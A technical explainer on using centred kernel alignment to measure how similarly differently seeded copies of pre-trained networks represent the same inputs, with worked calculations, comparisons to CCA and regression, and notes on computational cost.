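# Measuring the stability of pre-trained feature extractors across random seeds with centred kernel alignment

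## What does it mean for a pre-trained feature extractor to be stable across random seeds?

A pre-trained feature extractor is a neural network whose internal activations serve as input to another, usually simpler, model. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which the network learns from a large general dataset, often without labels. A language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words, and an image model might learn to produce matching outputs for two crops of the same photograph. Someone who wants to identify plant species or sort hospital notes can then start from that network instead of random weights.

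A random seed is the number that determines the random choices made during a training run. Repeating the same pre-training with a new seed produces a second network with different weights. The feature extractor is stable across seeds if the two networks are interchangeable, which depends on what they are used for. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures only one kind of interchangeability, scoring from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another.

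### Frozen features and fine-tuning

There are two common ways to use a pre-trained network for a new task. Fine-tuning continues training the network on that task, which changes its weights. Freezing keeps those weights fixed and trains only a small model on top of the network.

The simplest such model is a linear probe. It multiplies the feature vector *h* by a weight matrix *W*, adds a bias *b*, and converts the result into class probabilities with the softmax function. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed probes as measuring instruments and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They kept the probe's training signal from flowing back into the network so that training the probe could not change the features it measured.

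Frozen features are now good enough to build other models on. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter image model without labels. A linear classifier on its frozen output reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. They also built an object detector with 100 million trainable parameters on the same frozen network, and it slightly outperformed detectors that had been fine-tuned in full.

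Stability across seeds matters much more when a feature extractor is used with a linear probe than when it is fine-tuned. Fine-tuning can change the features learned in pre-training, but a linear probe can only draw flat boundaries through the existing arrangement of inputs. If a different seed would have produced a different arrangement, the probe's user still has to work with the one they were given.

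### What the seed controls

The obvious random choice in training is the initial weights. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists several others: the order of the training examples, random changes to them such as flipping an image, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Low-level graphics-card libraries also add small variations that no seed controls. In the library Summers and Dinneen tested, a user can only turn these variations off, which reduces speed by about 15%.

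Papers differ in what they mean by "seed". In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), it covers initial weights, dropout and data shuffling. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) varies the initial weights and what it calls batch composition. Its software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so two of its runs train on sequences that are cut differently, not just ordered differently.

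The choice of which source of randomness to vary matters less than one might expect. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 small image classifiers for each source, holding the others fixed. Each source alone gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points, and all of them together gave 0.26. Changing a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer's number format allows produced nearly as much variation as all the sources combined, because training amplifies even tiny differences. Their networks were small (a 14-layer image classifier and a three-layer language model), so the sources may not have such similar effects in large pre-trained models, but the results suggest that "differs only in seed" means roughly the same thing even when two papers seed different things.

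### Why the seed of a downloaded copy matters

Few people who use a pre-trained network chose its seed. Pre-training is expensive, so one laboratory does it once and everyone else downloads the resulting weights. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) notes that most published results on BERT, a Google text encoder studied in thousands of papers, therefore rest on a small number of released copies. The paper distinguishes the artifact (one particular set of weights) from the procedure that produced it (the architecture, data, initialisation scheme and loss function). If a researcher finds that a probe can read grammatical number from the features of a single copy of BERT, the finding applies to that artifact, and more copies are needed to tell whether it holds for the procedure.

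*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows how differently models that vary only in random seed can generalise after fine-tuning. Yang and Park pre-trained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, varying only the initial weights and the data order. All the final losses fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, computing angles between pairs of cities, with examples that never mixed the Americas with the rest of the world. On test questions that did mix them, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Pre-training loss was little help in picking a good model, since only two of the 27 with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised well.

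This result comes from a toy world with a deliberately awkward test, and it concerns fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that a sevenfold spread is typical of frozen image or text encoders. It does show that two copies with the same loss can differ in usefulness.

### Same scores, same predictions, same arrangement

"Stable" can describe at least three properties, and a set of networks may have one without the others. *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning* (Du and Nguyen, 2023) illustrates this with two classifiers, each of which is right on exactly the half of the test items that the other gets wrong. Both score 50%, so a measure based only on the spread of scores would show perfect stability, even though the classifiers disagree on every item.

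Real networks show a milder form of this. The image classifiers of Summers and Dinneen had accuracies close to 90%, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a point, but two of them typically disagreed on 10.7% of the test images. Such copies are interchangeable for a leaderboard, but not for medical scans, where a patient's result could depend on which copy was used.

Du and Nguyen point out that these networks have far more parameters than they need, so two of them can make identical predictions from different hidden representations. They can differ in which images sit close together in feature space, which sit far apart, and along which directions the whole collection spreads out. CKA compares these arrangements without using labels or predictions.

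Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, that if two networks behave differently on the same inputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer alone explains the difference in behaviour. But we can infer little about two networks' representations from similar behaviour. Nor does a high representational similarity score guarantee similar behaviour, because every score ignores some differences by design, and those differences may affect behaviour.

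A feature extractor makes no task predictions until someone trains a probe on it. Scores and predictions therefore depend on both the extractor and the task, and an extractor that is stable across seeds on one task may not be stable on another. CKA compares the arrangement of inputs, which is available before anyone has picked a task. This is a large part of CKA's appeal, but it also means that a CKA value cannot replace a measurement of downstream reliability, the degree to which features serve new tasks equally well whichever seed produced them.

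### Why features cannot be compared one by one

Correlating each feature in one copy with the same-numbered feature in the other fails as a measure of stability, as a network with two features shows. Suppose input A produces the features (3, 1), input B produces (1, 2), and the output layer computes a weighted sum of the features with weights (2, −1). The outputs are 5 for A and 0 for B. The table compares this network with two others that compute the same outputs.

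| Network | Features of A | Features of B | Output weights | Output for A | Output for B | Distance from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 2.24 |
| Features swapped | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 5 | 0 | 2.24 |
| Features rotated by 45° | (1.41, 2.83) | (−0.71, 2.12) | (2.12, 0.71) | 5 | 0 | 2.24 |

Feature 1 is larger for A than for B in the original network but smaller in the swapped one. A coordinate-by-coordinate comparison would make these two networks look like opposites, although only the order of the features has changed. The rotated network is even harder to compare this way, because each of its features is a blend of both original ones and no relabelling will recover them. In every case, a matching change to the output weights cancels the change to the features, and the distance between A and B stays the same.

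The general rule is short. Let *Q* be any orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection (swaps included). Because $Q^\top Q$ is the identity,

$$Wh = (WQ^\top)(Qh),$$

so a network with features *Qh* and output weights $WQ^\top$ gives exactly the outputs of a network with features *h* and weights *W*. As Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, observe, the training loss is then identical for both, and nothing in the output layer pushes two runs towards the same coordinates.

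Li and Ni point out that many image networks end in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so their features can never be negative. Such a network could not produce the −0.71 that the rotated network in the table gives for input B. The freedom of coordinates is therefore approximate, since features can always be swapped but only sometimes rotated.

In practice, individual features barely match across seeds. Li and Ni trained three copies of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from different seeds and correlated each of the 512 final-layer features with the feature at the same index in another copy. The average correlation was 0.003. They then used Procrustes alignment on half of the test images to find the rotation or reflection that best maps one copy's features onto another's, and measured the correlation again on the other half. It rose to 0.813, which shows that the copies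 had learned much the same representation in different coordinates.

A useful score must therefore give the same value however the features are rotated or reordered. Researchers disagree about whether it should ignore other changes too. A following linear layer could also undo a tenfold stretch along one axis, and Klabunde and colleagues report that some researchers would ignore stretches for that reason. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced CKA, objected that when there are more features than inputs, a score that ignores every invertible linear map treats all full-rank representations as equivalent. CKA accordingly ignores rotations, reflections and overall scale, but is sensitive to stretching along one axis.

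### The basic cross-seed test

The test starts with *S* copies of a network that differ only in seed, and one fixed set of *n* inputs. The tester runs each input through each copy with dropout switched off, and saves one vector per input. This gives *S* tables, each with *n* rows and one column per feature. The rows must be in the same order in every table because the test compares the copies on the same inputs, but the columns need not correspond.

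Most networks produce many vectors per input, so we have to choose how to get a single one. A convolutional image network ends with a grid of positions, each with its own features, and the usual step is to average over the grid. This step, called global average pooling, produced the 512 numbers in Li and Ni's experiment. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and often add an extra position, the class token, whose final vector serves as a summary of the whole image. Siméoni and colleagues attached their linear classifier to that vector. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) reports probes on the class token alone and on the class token joined to the pooled features. For text, a common choice is to average the vectors of all tokens in a passage. The choice affects the vectors and so, in general, the CKA value for the same pair of networks.

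The tester then scores every pair of copies and usually reports the average,

$$\overline{\mathrm{CKA}} = \frac{2}{S(S-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{CKA}(X_i, X_j),$$

where $X_i$ is the table from copy *i*. Du and Nguyen use the same average over pairs, with one minus CKA as the distance. There are *S*(*S*−1)/2 pairs, so 10 copies give 45 scores and 25 copies give 300. The growth is a nuisance: Summers and Dinneen had 100 runs per condition but computed CKA among only 25 of them because of the cost. The scores also overlap, since each copy takes part in *S*−1 of them. Three hundred pairs from 25 runs carry far less information about the training procedure than 300 independent pairs would, and one odd copy among ten drags down nine of the 45 scores at once. The full table of pairs makes such a copy easy to spot, while the average only looks a little low.

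Most testers take the vectors from the layer just before the output layer, where users normally attach their own model. Alain and Bengio argue that, in a classifier, this is also the layer that the training loss most directly pushes to make classes linearly separable. In their measurements on ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, a probe's error on ImageNet fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

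Features are usually taken from the final layer, but it is not always the best one. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 text-embedding tasks and found that in nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the final one, with average gains between 2% and 16%. For models of satellite imagery, *How to Embed Matters* (2026) found that in convolutional networks, intermediate stages gave the best features for quantities such as biomass. Anyone who uses features from an intermediate layer needs to run the cross-seed test on that layer, because a score from the final layer does not directly measure its stability.

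Measuring stability across seeds requires several copies of a model, each pre-trained separately, and few people would do this just to check a similarity score. Sellam and colleagues estimate that one BERT pre-training run takes about 1,728 hours of computing on Google's TPU chips, or four and a half days on 16 of them. They released the MultiBERTs, a set of 25 copies of BERT-Base that differ in initial weights and in the shuffling of the data. The PolyPythias provide similar copies of models that generate text. They extend Pythia, an open suite of language models, to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 snapshots saved from each run. An earlier project released ten runs of GPT-2 across two sizes. Comparable public sets are lacking at larger scales. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter models trained from different seeds,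 but the developers never made the intermediate snapshots public.

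## How does centred kernel alignment score the similarity of two sets of features?

CKA avoids having to pair up features by comparing inputs instead. It measures how similar every pair of inputs is within each network, then how well the two networks' patterns of similarity agree. If two photographs of dogs lie close together in one network and far from a photograph of a lorry, the score is higher when the same is true in the other network. Neuroscientists use the same strategy, called representational similarity analysis, to compare brain recordings. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) applied this strategy to networks trained from different random initialisations, with CKA as the score.

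### The calculation in four steps

A case with four inputs is small enough to work by hand. Take three patterns of values over the inputs:

$$u_1=\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad u_2=\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad u_3=\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

Each pattern has length 1, averages to zero and is uncorrelated with the other two. Suppose network A has the features $2u_1$ and $u_2$, while network B has $2u_1$ and $u_3$. The networks share their larger feature, and their smaller features have nothing to do with each other. With one row per input, the two tables are

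$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12\\1&-\tfrac12\\-1&\tfrac12\\-1&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12\\1&-\tfrac12\\-1&-\tfrac12\\-1&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

CKA **centres the columns** of *X* by subtracting from each feature its mean over the inputs. In matrix notation, this multiplies *X* by $H = I - \frac1n \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The example needs no change because its columns already average to zero, but real features rarely do. After a ReLU, nearly all features have positive means, and those means alone make networks look alike. If one network's only feature is (4, 4, 2, 2) and another's is (4, 2, 4, 2), the two features are uncorrelated, but without centring the steps below would give them a similarity of 0.81. With centring, they give 0.

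**Form the Gram matrices.** These are $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Entry (*i*, *j*) of *K* is the dot product of inputs *i* and *j* in network A. It is positive if the two inputs lie on the same side of the average and negative if they lie on opposite sides. Here

$$K=\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}5&3&-3&-5\\3&5&-5&-3\\-3&-5&5&3\\-5&-3&3&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad L=\tfrac14\begin{pmatrix}5&3&-5&-3\\3&5&-3&-5\\-5&-3&5&3\\-3&-5&3&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

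In both networks, inputs 1 and 2 are alike and so are inputs 3 and 4, but the input least like input 1 is input 4 in A and input 3 in B. Both matrices are *n* by *n* however many features the networks have, so CKA can also compare networks of different widths.

**Take HSIC.** The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) multiplies the two centred Gram matrices entry by entry and adds up the results:

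$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH).$$

The two copies of *H* do any centring that has not already been done. In the example, each row contributes (25 + 9 + 15 + 15)/16 = 4, so the four rows give 16 before the division by $(n-1)^2$. The divisor varies between published definitions. Kornblith and colleagues use $(n-1)^2$, *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) uses $n^2$, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out. The choice does not affect CKA, because the divisor cancels in the last step.

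**Normalise.** HSIC grows with the scale of the features, so CKA divides it by the value that each network gets when compared with itself:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{h_{KL}}{\sqrt{h_{KK}\,h_{LL}}},$$

where $h_{KL}$ is short for the HSIC of *K* and *L*, and $h_{KK}$ and $h_{LL}$ are the HSIC of each matrix with itself.

The squared entries in each row of *K* sum to (25 + 9 + 9 + 25)/16 = 4.25, so the total over the four rows is 17. The total for *L* is also 17. The score is therefore 16/17, or about 0.94, even though one of the two features in each network is unrelated to anything in the other.

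If we string out the *n*² entries of each centred Gram matrix into one long vector, CKA is also the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It equals 1 exactly when one matrix is a positive multiple of the other. Compared with ordinary correlation coefficients, CKA is on a squared scale. Josse and Holmes (2016), in *Measuring multivariate association and beyond*, point out that when each set has a single feature, the score is the square of the ordinary correlation, so a correlation of 0.9 becomes a CKA of 0.81.

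### The same score from the features

Linear CKA has a second formula that never compares inputs. For centred *X* and *Y*, the trace of a product stays the same when the last factor moves to the front, so

$$\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)=\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XX^\top Y)=\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. Setting *Y* equal to *X* gives $\mathrm{tr}(KK)=\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F^2$, and likewise for *L*. Substituting these into the ratio gives

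$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is the covariance between one feature of B and one feature of A, multiplied by *n* − 1. The numerator is thus a sum of squared covariances over all pairs of features. In the example,

$$Y^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^\top X=Y^\top Y=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

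which gives $16/(\sqrt{17}\cdot\sqrt{17})$, the same 16/17.

This form shows that the score, unlike a cosine in general, cannot be negative, because a sum of squares is at least zero. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, prove the same for other valid measures of similarity between inputs. Linear CKA is zero only when every feature of one network is uncorrelated with every feature of the other. As Josse and Holmes warn, a score of zero rules out a linear relationship but not a curved one.

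The two formulas also require different amounts of computation and memory. With 10,000 inputs and 512 features per network, a Gram matrix has 100 million entries, while $Y^\top X$ has about 262,000. With 500 inputs and 4,000 features, the Gram matrices are smaller.

### Weighting by variance

The unrelated features in the example lower the score by only 1/17 because CKA weights each direction by its variance. Rewriting the formula in terms of eigenvectors shows the weights.

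A centred Gram matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so it splits into a sum

$$K=\sum_i \lambda_i\,u_iu_i^\top,\qquad L=\sum_j \mu_j\,v_jv_j^\top .$$

The unit vector $u_i$ gives the position of every input along network A's *i*-th principal component, up to scale. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is *n* − 1 times the variance along that component. The vectors $v_j$ and eigenvalues $\mu_j$ do the same for network B. The trace of $u_iu_i^\top v_jv_j^\top$ is $(u_i\cdot v_j)^2$, so

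$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i\,\mu_j\,(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

The factor $(u_i\cdot v_j)^2$ is 1 if the two components arrange the inputs identically and 0 if they are uncorrelated. The weight $\lambda_i\mu_j$ is large only if both components carry a lot of variance in their networks. In the example, the shared component contributes 4 × 4 = 16, while the small components would have added 1 × 1 = 1 if they had matched. Because the weights multiply two eigenvalues, the shared component accounts for 94% of the maximum score with only 80% of each network's variance. The score can therefore be near 1 even if the small components disagree completely.

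Two older ways of comparing tables use the same overlaps with different weights. One is linear regression, which predicts each feature of A from all the features of B and records the share of A's variance that the prediction explains. The other is canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It looks for the weighted combination of A's features and the weighted combination of B's features that correlate most strongly, then for the next such pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. In the notation above, where the sum over *j* covers the components of B with non-zero variance, the share explained by regression and the mean squared canonical correlation are

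$$R^2_{\text{regression}}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i},\qquad R^2_{\text{CCA}}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j(u_i\cdot v_j)^2}{p},$$

with *p* the number of features in the narrower network. CKA weights by the variance in both networks, regression by the variance in one, and CCA by neither. Kornblith and colleagues show that a regularised version of CCA, suitably normalised, passes continuously from one to another as its penalties grow.

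The table compares network A, with features $(2u_1, u_2)$, with four possible second networks.

| Second network | What it shares with A | CKA | Regression | Mean squared CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rotated by any angle | Everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(2u_1, u_3)$ | The large feature | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| $(2u_3, u_2)$ | The small feature | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| $(u_1, 2u_2)$ | Both features, with their sizes exchanged | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |

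CCA gives the second and third networks the same score, although one shares most of A's variance and the other shares little. Any linear function of A's features is also a linear function of the features of the network in the last row. An unrestricted linear probe could therefore learn exactly the same things from either network, yet CKA is below one half. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights would give different results for the two networks, because it needs larger weights to use a feature that varies less. Which score is more appropriate depends partly on how people will use the features.

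### What leaves the score unchanged

Multiplying the features by an orthogonal matrix *Q* does not change the Gram matrix, since $(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. Rotations, reflections and reorderings of the features therefore do not change CKA. Multiplying all features by the same number *c* multiplies the Gram matrix by *c*², which cancels in the normalisation. Adding a constant to a feature does not change CKA either, because centring removes the constant.

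Kornblith and colleagues chose these invariances partly based on how networks learn. If the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as independent Gaussian values, training on rotated activations produces the same distribution of outcomes as training on the originals. But stretching the activations along one axis changes training. In the linear case, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most.

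Any score that ignores rotations, reflections and the scale of individual features must ignore every invertible linear map, as CCA does. This is because the singular value decomposition breaks any invertible matrix into a rotation or reflection, followed by a separate rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection.

Kornblith and colleagues object to invariance under all invertible linear transformations because of a theorem. Let *X* and *Y* be any two tables with *n* rows (inputs) and *p* columns (features), both of rank *n*, which requires *p* ≥ *n*. If a score *s* satisfies $s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)$ for every invertible *A* and every *Z*, then $s(X,Z)=s(Y,Z)$ for every *Z*.

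The proof constructs a matrix that turns one table into the other. We extend *X* to an invertible square matrix *X*′ by adding *p* − *n* rows that are linearly independent of its existing rows and of each other. We extend *Y* to *Y*′ in the same way. The matrix $A=X'^{-1}Y'$ is then invertible, and the top *n* rows of $X'A=Y'$ are $XA=Y$. Therefore, $s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$.

A trained network therefore scores no differently from a table of random numbers. In the four-input example, every centred feature is a combination of $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, because four numbers that sum to zero have only three degrees of freedom. Any three linearly independent centred features span all the available patterns, so CCA gives any two networks with such features a perfect score, whatever they have learned. The same would happen with a 512-feature final layer and 500 images, provided the features have full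 rank. CKA remains defined, and it is still informative in the theorem's sense because stretching the features changes it, though small samples distort its value in other ways.

Kornblith and colleagues also give empirical reasons for using scale. Networks trained from different initialisations develop similar large principal components. Distances between inputs depend mainly on those components, so they are also similar across networks. Distances in feature space are also useful, since methods that transfer the style of one image to another rely on them.

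### Linear and Gaussian kernels

The dot product is only one way to measure how similar two inputs are. A kernel is any function of two inputs that equals a dot product after some mapping of the inputs into another, possibly infinite-dimensional, space. Putting a kernel's values into the Gram matrices and following the same steps gives another version of CKA. The usual alternative is the Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function or RBF kernel:

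$$k(x_i,x_j)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kornblith and colleagues set it to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so multiplying all the features by the same factor doesn't change the score. Two inputs at the median distance have a similarity of 0.46 when the fraction is 0.8, but only about 0.000004 when it is 0.2, so at the smaller fraction only close neighbours affect the score. A Gaussian kernel can also detect curved relationships when every covariance is zero. Because its feature space is infinite-dimensional, the calculation can't use the shortcut through $Y^\top X$ and needs the full Gram matrices.

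As the bandwidth σ grows, Gaussian CKA approaches linear CKA. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, explains this through the geometry of the two kernels. When σ is large compared with the distance *d* between two inputs, the exponential is close to $1-d^2/2\sigma^2$. Centring removes the constant 1 and leaves a multiple of the centred matrix of $-d^2/2$ values, which is identical to the centred matrix of dot products. CKA's normalisation then cancels the factor $1/\sigma^2$. The same identity means that linear CKA depends only on the distances between inputs, so it measures how they are arranged relative to one another.

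If we measure the bandwidth σ in units of the median distance, the gap between the two versions shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². The gap also depends on ρ, the ratio of the largest distance between inputs to the median distance. Alvarez restates an earlier bound, which says that the gap is at most a constant times (ρ/σ)² whenever ρ is no more than 2σ. One extreme outlier can raise ρ considerably, and the two kernels then need a wider bandwidth to agree.

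Kornblith and colleagues tried bandwidths between 0.2 and 0.8 times the median distance, which are far from this limit, so their finding that the two kernels gave similar results in most experiments is empirical. Most later work has nevertheless used the linear kernel. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) justified this choice on the grounds that nonlinear kernels gave no meaningful improvement.

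### Where the score came from

Linear CKA is identical to the RV coefficient, which statisticians had used since the 1970s. RV is short for "R-vector", and the coefficient extends the correlation *r* to groups of variables. In *A Unifying Tool for Linear Multivariate Statistical Methods*, Robert and Escoufier (1976) used it as people now use CKA, to measure how similar two configurations of the same *n* points are. They showed that principal component analysis, multivariate regression, discriminant analysis and several other classical methods all maximise the coefficient under different constraints. The coefficient spread mainly outside computing. Of the applied papers citing the original work, Josse and Holmes found that 40% came from ecology and almost 30% from food science and the analysis of taste tests.

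Machine learning researchers reached the same formula through kernels. Some learning algorithms use their data only through a Gram matrix, so their users need to know whether a given kernel suits a task. Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, proposed comparing the kernel's Gram matrix with an ideal one, whose entries are +1 for pairs of inputs with the same label and −1 for pairs with different labels. Their score, kernel alignment, was the cosine between the two matrices, without centring. Separately, Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, introduced HSIC to test whether two sets of variables are independent.

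Cortes and colleagues added the centring in work that culminated in their 2012 paper. They gave a simple example in which the uncentred score is too low. A fraction α of the data lies at (−1, 0) with the label −1, and the rest lies at (1, 0) with the label +1, so a vertical line separates the classes perfectly. With the kernel $x\cdot x'+1$, the uncentred alignment between kernel and labels is $\sqrt{\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2}$, which falls to 0.71 when the classes are equally large. The centred alignment is 1 for any mixture of the two classes.

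The difference also appeared on real data. Across a set of kernels for classifying DNA splice sites, the centred score had a correlation of 0.95 with accuracy, compared with −0.45 for the uncentred score. On the other four datasets, both scores correlated positively with accuracy. The centred score's correlation was higher on all four, but only slightly on two of them.

Kornblith and colleagues then replaced the label matrix with the Gram matrix of a second network. Xiong and colleagues study a related measure, the centred kernel distance, whose square is HSIC(*K*, *K*) + HSIC(*L*, *L*) − 2 HSIC(*K*, *L*). It is the distance between two centred Gram matrices, whereas CKA is the cosine of the angle between them. Unlike CKA, the squared distance can be estimated without bias.

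### Why CKA displaced canonical correlation analysis

Before 2019, researchers comparing networks mostly used CCA or one of two refinements. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) discards the smallest principal components before running CCA. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to the canonical directions that account for more of one network's features. Studies using such methods had suggested that the intermediate layers of networks trained from different initialisations had little in common. Kornblith and colleagues suspected the methods caused this result and devised a test for which the correct answer was known.

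One test of similarity scores used ten copies of a small convolutional network, trained from different initialisations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Each layer of one copy was matched to the layer in another copy with the highest similarity score. A good score should be highest for the layer in the same position. The output layer was excluded, which left nine candidates, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

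| Score | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC (CKA without normalisation) | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.2 of the median distance | 80.6% |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.4 | 99.1% |
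| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.8 | 99.3% |

The CCA variants did about as well as guessing, or worse. Kornblith and colleagues tried other cut-offs for SVCCA, and none revealed the order of the layers. Csiszárik and colleagues attribute CCA's weakness to the emphasis it puts on directions with little variance and a lot of noise. The results in the table fit that explanation, since regression, which weights by the variance in one network, scores between CCA and CKA. Weighting by variance is not enough, though, since linear HSIC has the same numerator as CKA but found the right layer only 22.2% of the time. Without normalisation, a layer can score higher than the correct one just because its activations are larger.

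By 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues were calling CKA the state of the art, and in 2025 Lu and colleagues called it one of the most widely used measures for comparing neural representations.

The case for CKA over CCA is weaker for Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, so guessing would be right about 8% of the time. They took the vectors of 75,804 tokens at four points within each sublayer.

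| Score | After layer normalisation | After per-feature scaling | After attention or feed-forward step | After adding the sublayer's input back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 87.8% | 87.8% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Linear CKA | 78.6% | 95.6% | 86.0% | 73.6% |
| Gaussian CKA, σ = 0.4 | 92.3% | 96.5% | 89.1% | 98.1% |

All the scores tested did far better than guessing here, and CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. The exception is the point just after the network rescales each feature separately. Rescaling does not affect CCA, so its result stays the same, while linear CKA's improves by 17 percentage points. The choice of kernel also mattered more than it had for the convolutional networks. The Gaussian kernel with σ = 0.4 did better than the linear one at every point, by almost 25 percentage points at the last. Someone comparing Transformer copies across seeds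 therefore has reason to compute CKA with both kernels, even though the linear one is the convention.

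## Why are the examples subsampled, and how many are enough?

Published CKA scores seldom cover every available input. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, yet comparisons of networks trained on it have used between 1,000 and 30,000 images. For some layers and kernels, the computation CKA requires grows with the square of the number of inputs, which is the usual explanation for subsampling. That explanation doesn't apply to linear CKA on pooled features, the most common case in cross-seed tests.

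### The cost of using everything

A Gram matrix for *n* inputs has *n*² entries, and each entry takes 8 bytes in double precision. For each network, the matrix takes 20 GB for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and about 13 TB for the training set. The feature form of linear CKA needs only matrices such as $Y^\top X$, whose size depends on the number of features *p*.

| Inputs | Features per input | Gram matrix (*n* × *n*) | Feature matrix (*p* × *p*) |
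|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 768 | 0.8 GB | 4.7 MB |
| 50,000 | 768 | 20 GB | 4.7 MB |
| 1.28 million | 768 | 13 TB | 4.7 MB |
| 10,000 | 150,528 | 0.8 GB | 181 GB |

The feature tables *X* and *Y* don't have to fit in memory either. If $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two networks' uncentred feature vectors for input *i*, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are their means, then the centred product is

$$Y^\top HX=\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top-n\,\bar y\,\bar x^\top .$$

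A program can add each batch to running totals and then discard the features. The last term does the centring at the end. Double precision is advisable because the two terms almost cancel when features have large means. This takes about *np*² multiplications instead of *n*²*p*, which is 65 times fewer for 50,000 inputs and 768 features.

With pooled features and a linear kernel, CKA can be computed without the computation growing quadratically with the number of examples. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, subsampled their larger image datasets, reasoning that CKA needs the full kernel matrix. This is true for the Gaussian kernel they used as a check, but not for the linear kernel they used for their main results.

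Memory use again grows with the square of the number of inputs when the kernel is Gaussian, because that kernel has no feature form. At 30,000 inputs, each network's Gram matrix takes 7.2 GB. The same growth occurs with unpooled layers. A vision transformer that cuts an image into a 14 × 14 grid, with 768 features at each position, produces 150,528 numbers per image, and the feature-by-feature matrix grows to 181 GB. The Gram matrix is smaller than this for any sample of fewer than 150,528 images.

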